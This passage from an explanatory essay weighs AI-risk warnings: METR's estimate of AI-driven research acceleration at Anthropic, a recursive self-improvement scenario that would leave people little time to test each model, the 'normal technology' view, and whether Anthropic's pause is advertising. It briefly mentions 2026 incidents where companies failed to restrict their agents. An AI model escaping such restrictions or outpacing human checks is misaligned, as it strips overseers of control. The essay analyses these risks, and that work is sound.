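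The employees could even be right about their own tasks without contradicting METR's estimate for the company. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

With f = 0.55 and s = 12, this comes to about 2. If AI did the same 55% of the work instantly, the company would be only about 2.2 times as fast as before, because the remaining 45% would take as long as it did before. To speed up much more, the company would need AI to take over more of the work. METR found that AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers for now, but it saw signs that models working alone would soon contribute more. It saw no obvious bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

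The fear of runaway improvement depends on the acceleration continuing. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Rodriguez explains that each better model could do more of the research, so the next would arrive sooner and leave people less time to check it. If a new generation of models takes 12 months and AI doubles the pace once but brings no further speedup, each later generation takes six months. But if every generation takes three-quarters as long as the one before, the times are 12 months, 9, 6.75 and so on, and an unlimited number of generations would in theory fit into four years. In practice, some step, such as the training run, would set a minimum time for each generation, but by then people might have very little time to test each model.

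Anthropic's threshold addresses this. Zinner explains that a doubling alone doesn't meet it. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner adds that the figures in the private version of the August report implied a factor of 1.97, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that it did not think its newest released model had met the threshold. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

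So the August finding is out of date, but the finding that replaced it is partly a forecast. Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when, whereas the carmakers gave dates for their forecasts. In Anthropic's favour, it started from a measured acceleration that an outside group had examined, and waiting for certainty would defeat the purpose of an early warning.

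The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are credible, but a company with something to hide could also give them. METR was at least able to see the evidence before Anthropic removed it, whereas California's regulators did not have that access after the Cruise crash.

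METR also agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) called it "very unlikely" that its tests had missed severe and pervasive faults in the models' aims. METR and Anthropic are two of the best-informed groups outside government, and they worry most about the next few generations of models.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-developed case that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world as electricity did, profoundly but over decades. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slower stage in which people and organisations adopt those products and rearrange their work. They argue that rapid invention does little to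 speed up this last stage, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm.

Electricity took decades to spread through American factories. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power. That share took about two more decades to reach half, as the economic historian Paul David described in 1990. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The larger gains came when they redesigned their buildings around many small motors.

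If firms adopt AI at anything like this pace, governments will have years to respond to lost jobs. *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* asked about the absence of both growth and job losses, which this theory predicts. Some of the companies' financial accounts also fit the theory. Világgazdaság reports that OpenAI may spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, a gap about 80% larger than earlier forecasts. But it also reports that the company expects revenue of $35 billion, which is a lot for a business that launched its main product four years ago.

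The theory is less convincing about AI research. An AI company doesn't have to wait for customers to rearrange their work, because it can use a new model itself as soon as training ends. If METR is right, AI has made the most difference in AI research. The theory is also less convincing about agents that break into computers, because they can do so whether or not the owners have adopted AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer this too, by distinguishing what a system can do from the power people give it. They expect organisations to limit that power with ordinary safeguards such as restricted access and monitoring, and they would rather prepare society to withstand failures than try to stop dangerous models from being built. The incidents of 2026 count against their confidence in safeguards, since the companies had meant to restrict their agents and failed. Preparing for failures would still be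 useful, whether or not AI is a normal technology.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of neural networks, doubts their abilities. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, he published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Neural networks have since done much that sceptics thought was far off, though they still make confident false statements, which was one of his main complaints. Despite his doubts, Marcus signed the letter of March 2023, fearing that companies would release unreliable systems to millions of people.

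### Are the warnings advertising?

Amodei writes that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking rules that suit it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article from Tech Trenches, makes the charge in detail. Its author has been hearing since 2019 that AI is terribly dangerous and that the government should regulate it. GPT-2 came out that year, and Amodei, then at OpenAI, co-wrote the paper on it. He therefore has his own record of warning about AI, though hardly one of false alarms, since the main fault of the GPT-2 warning was that it came too early.

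The article mainly criticises the training delay of at least six weeks that Amodei announced on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. It objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date and that Anthropic alone will decide when it is ready to begin. Anthropic also kept releasing products. One model came out ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more came out ten days before the flotation.

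The article also gives the best reply. In its prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" and warned that safety measures could cost it revenue. A company that lies in a prospectus risks being sued, so the author accepts that Anthropic did delay something. The delay was probably genuine, and the remaining question is how much it cost.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would give up half of it, though smaller-scale research continued and made up for part of the lost time. UA.News reports that the company is also moving more than 100 employees to safety and related work, in addition to the dozens already moved. This takes staff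 away from other work, which a company that wanted only publicity could have avoided.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise doesn't reveal what investors thought of the delay, because a major share index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy. Investors may also have expected the delay to save money. Világgazdaság reports that only 27% of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went on running its models for paying customers. Much of the rest went on training and research, so slowing those down could raise profits for a while.

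METR's findings don't fit well with the charge that the alarm is advertising. Investors would welcome AI that doubles the pace of research, so a company looking for publicity would be tempted to exaggerate the acceleration. METR found that Anthropic's public report in August had understated it. Anthropic may have been cautious, or it may have wanted to avoid the obligations that came with its threshold, but in either case it was not overselling its models on the point that now causes most alarm. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that they give it free access to their models.

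The laws Amodei wants are harder to judge. According to the newsletter, he would make every leading laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days, which doesn't apply to safety research. A rule with outside inspectors would address the complaint that nobody can verify that a laboratory has paused. It could also burden smaller rivals more than Anthropic, which has just raised $81 billion, so the company may sincerely support the rule and also be well placed to benefit from it.

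Some of the people most worried about AI think Anthropic is doing too little. Zvi Mowshowitz, who defended ignoring most alarms, is worried about this one. His *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to race too, and that even its best safety practices are "woefully inadequate". If he is right, Anthropic's modest steps show how strong the pressure to compete is, and they don't prove that the company disbelieves its own warnings.

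The charge that warnings are advertising also applies only to people with something to sell. Bengio is a university professor. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, and Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic. They can gain attention from a warning and can be mistaken, but their warnings don't help them sell a model.
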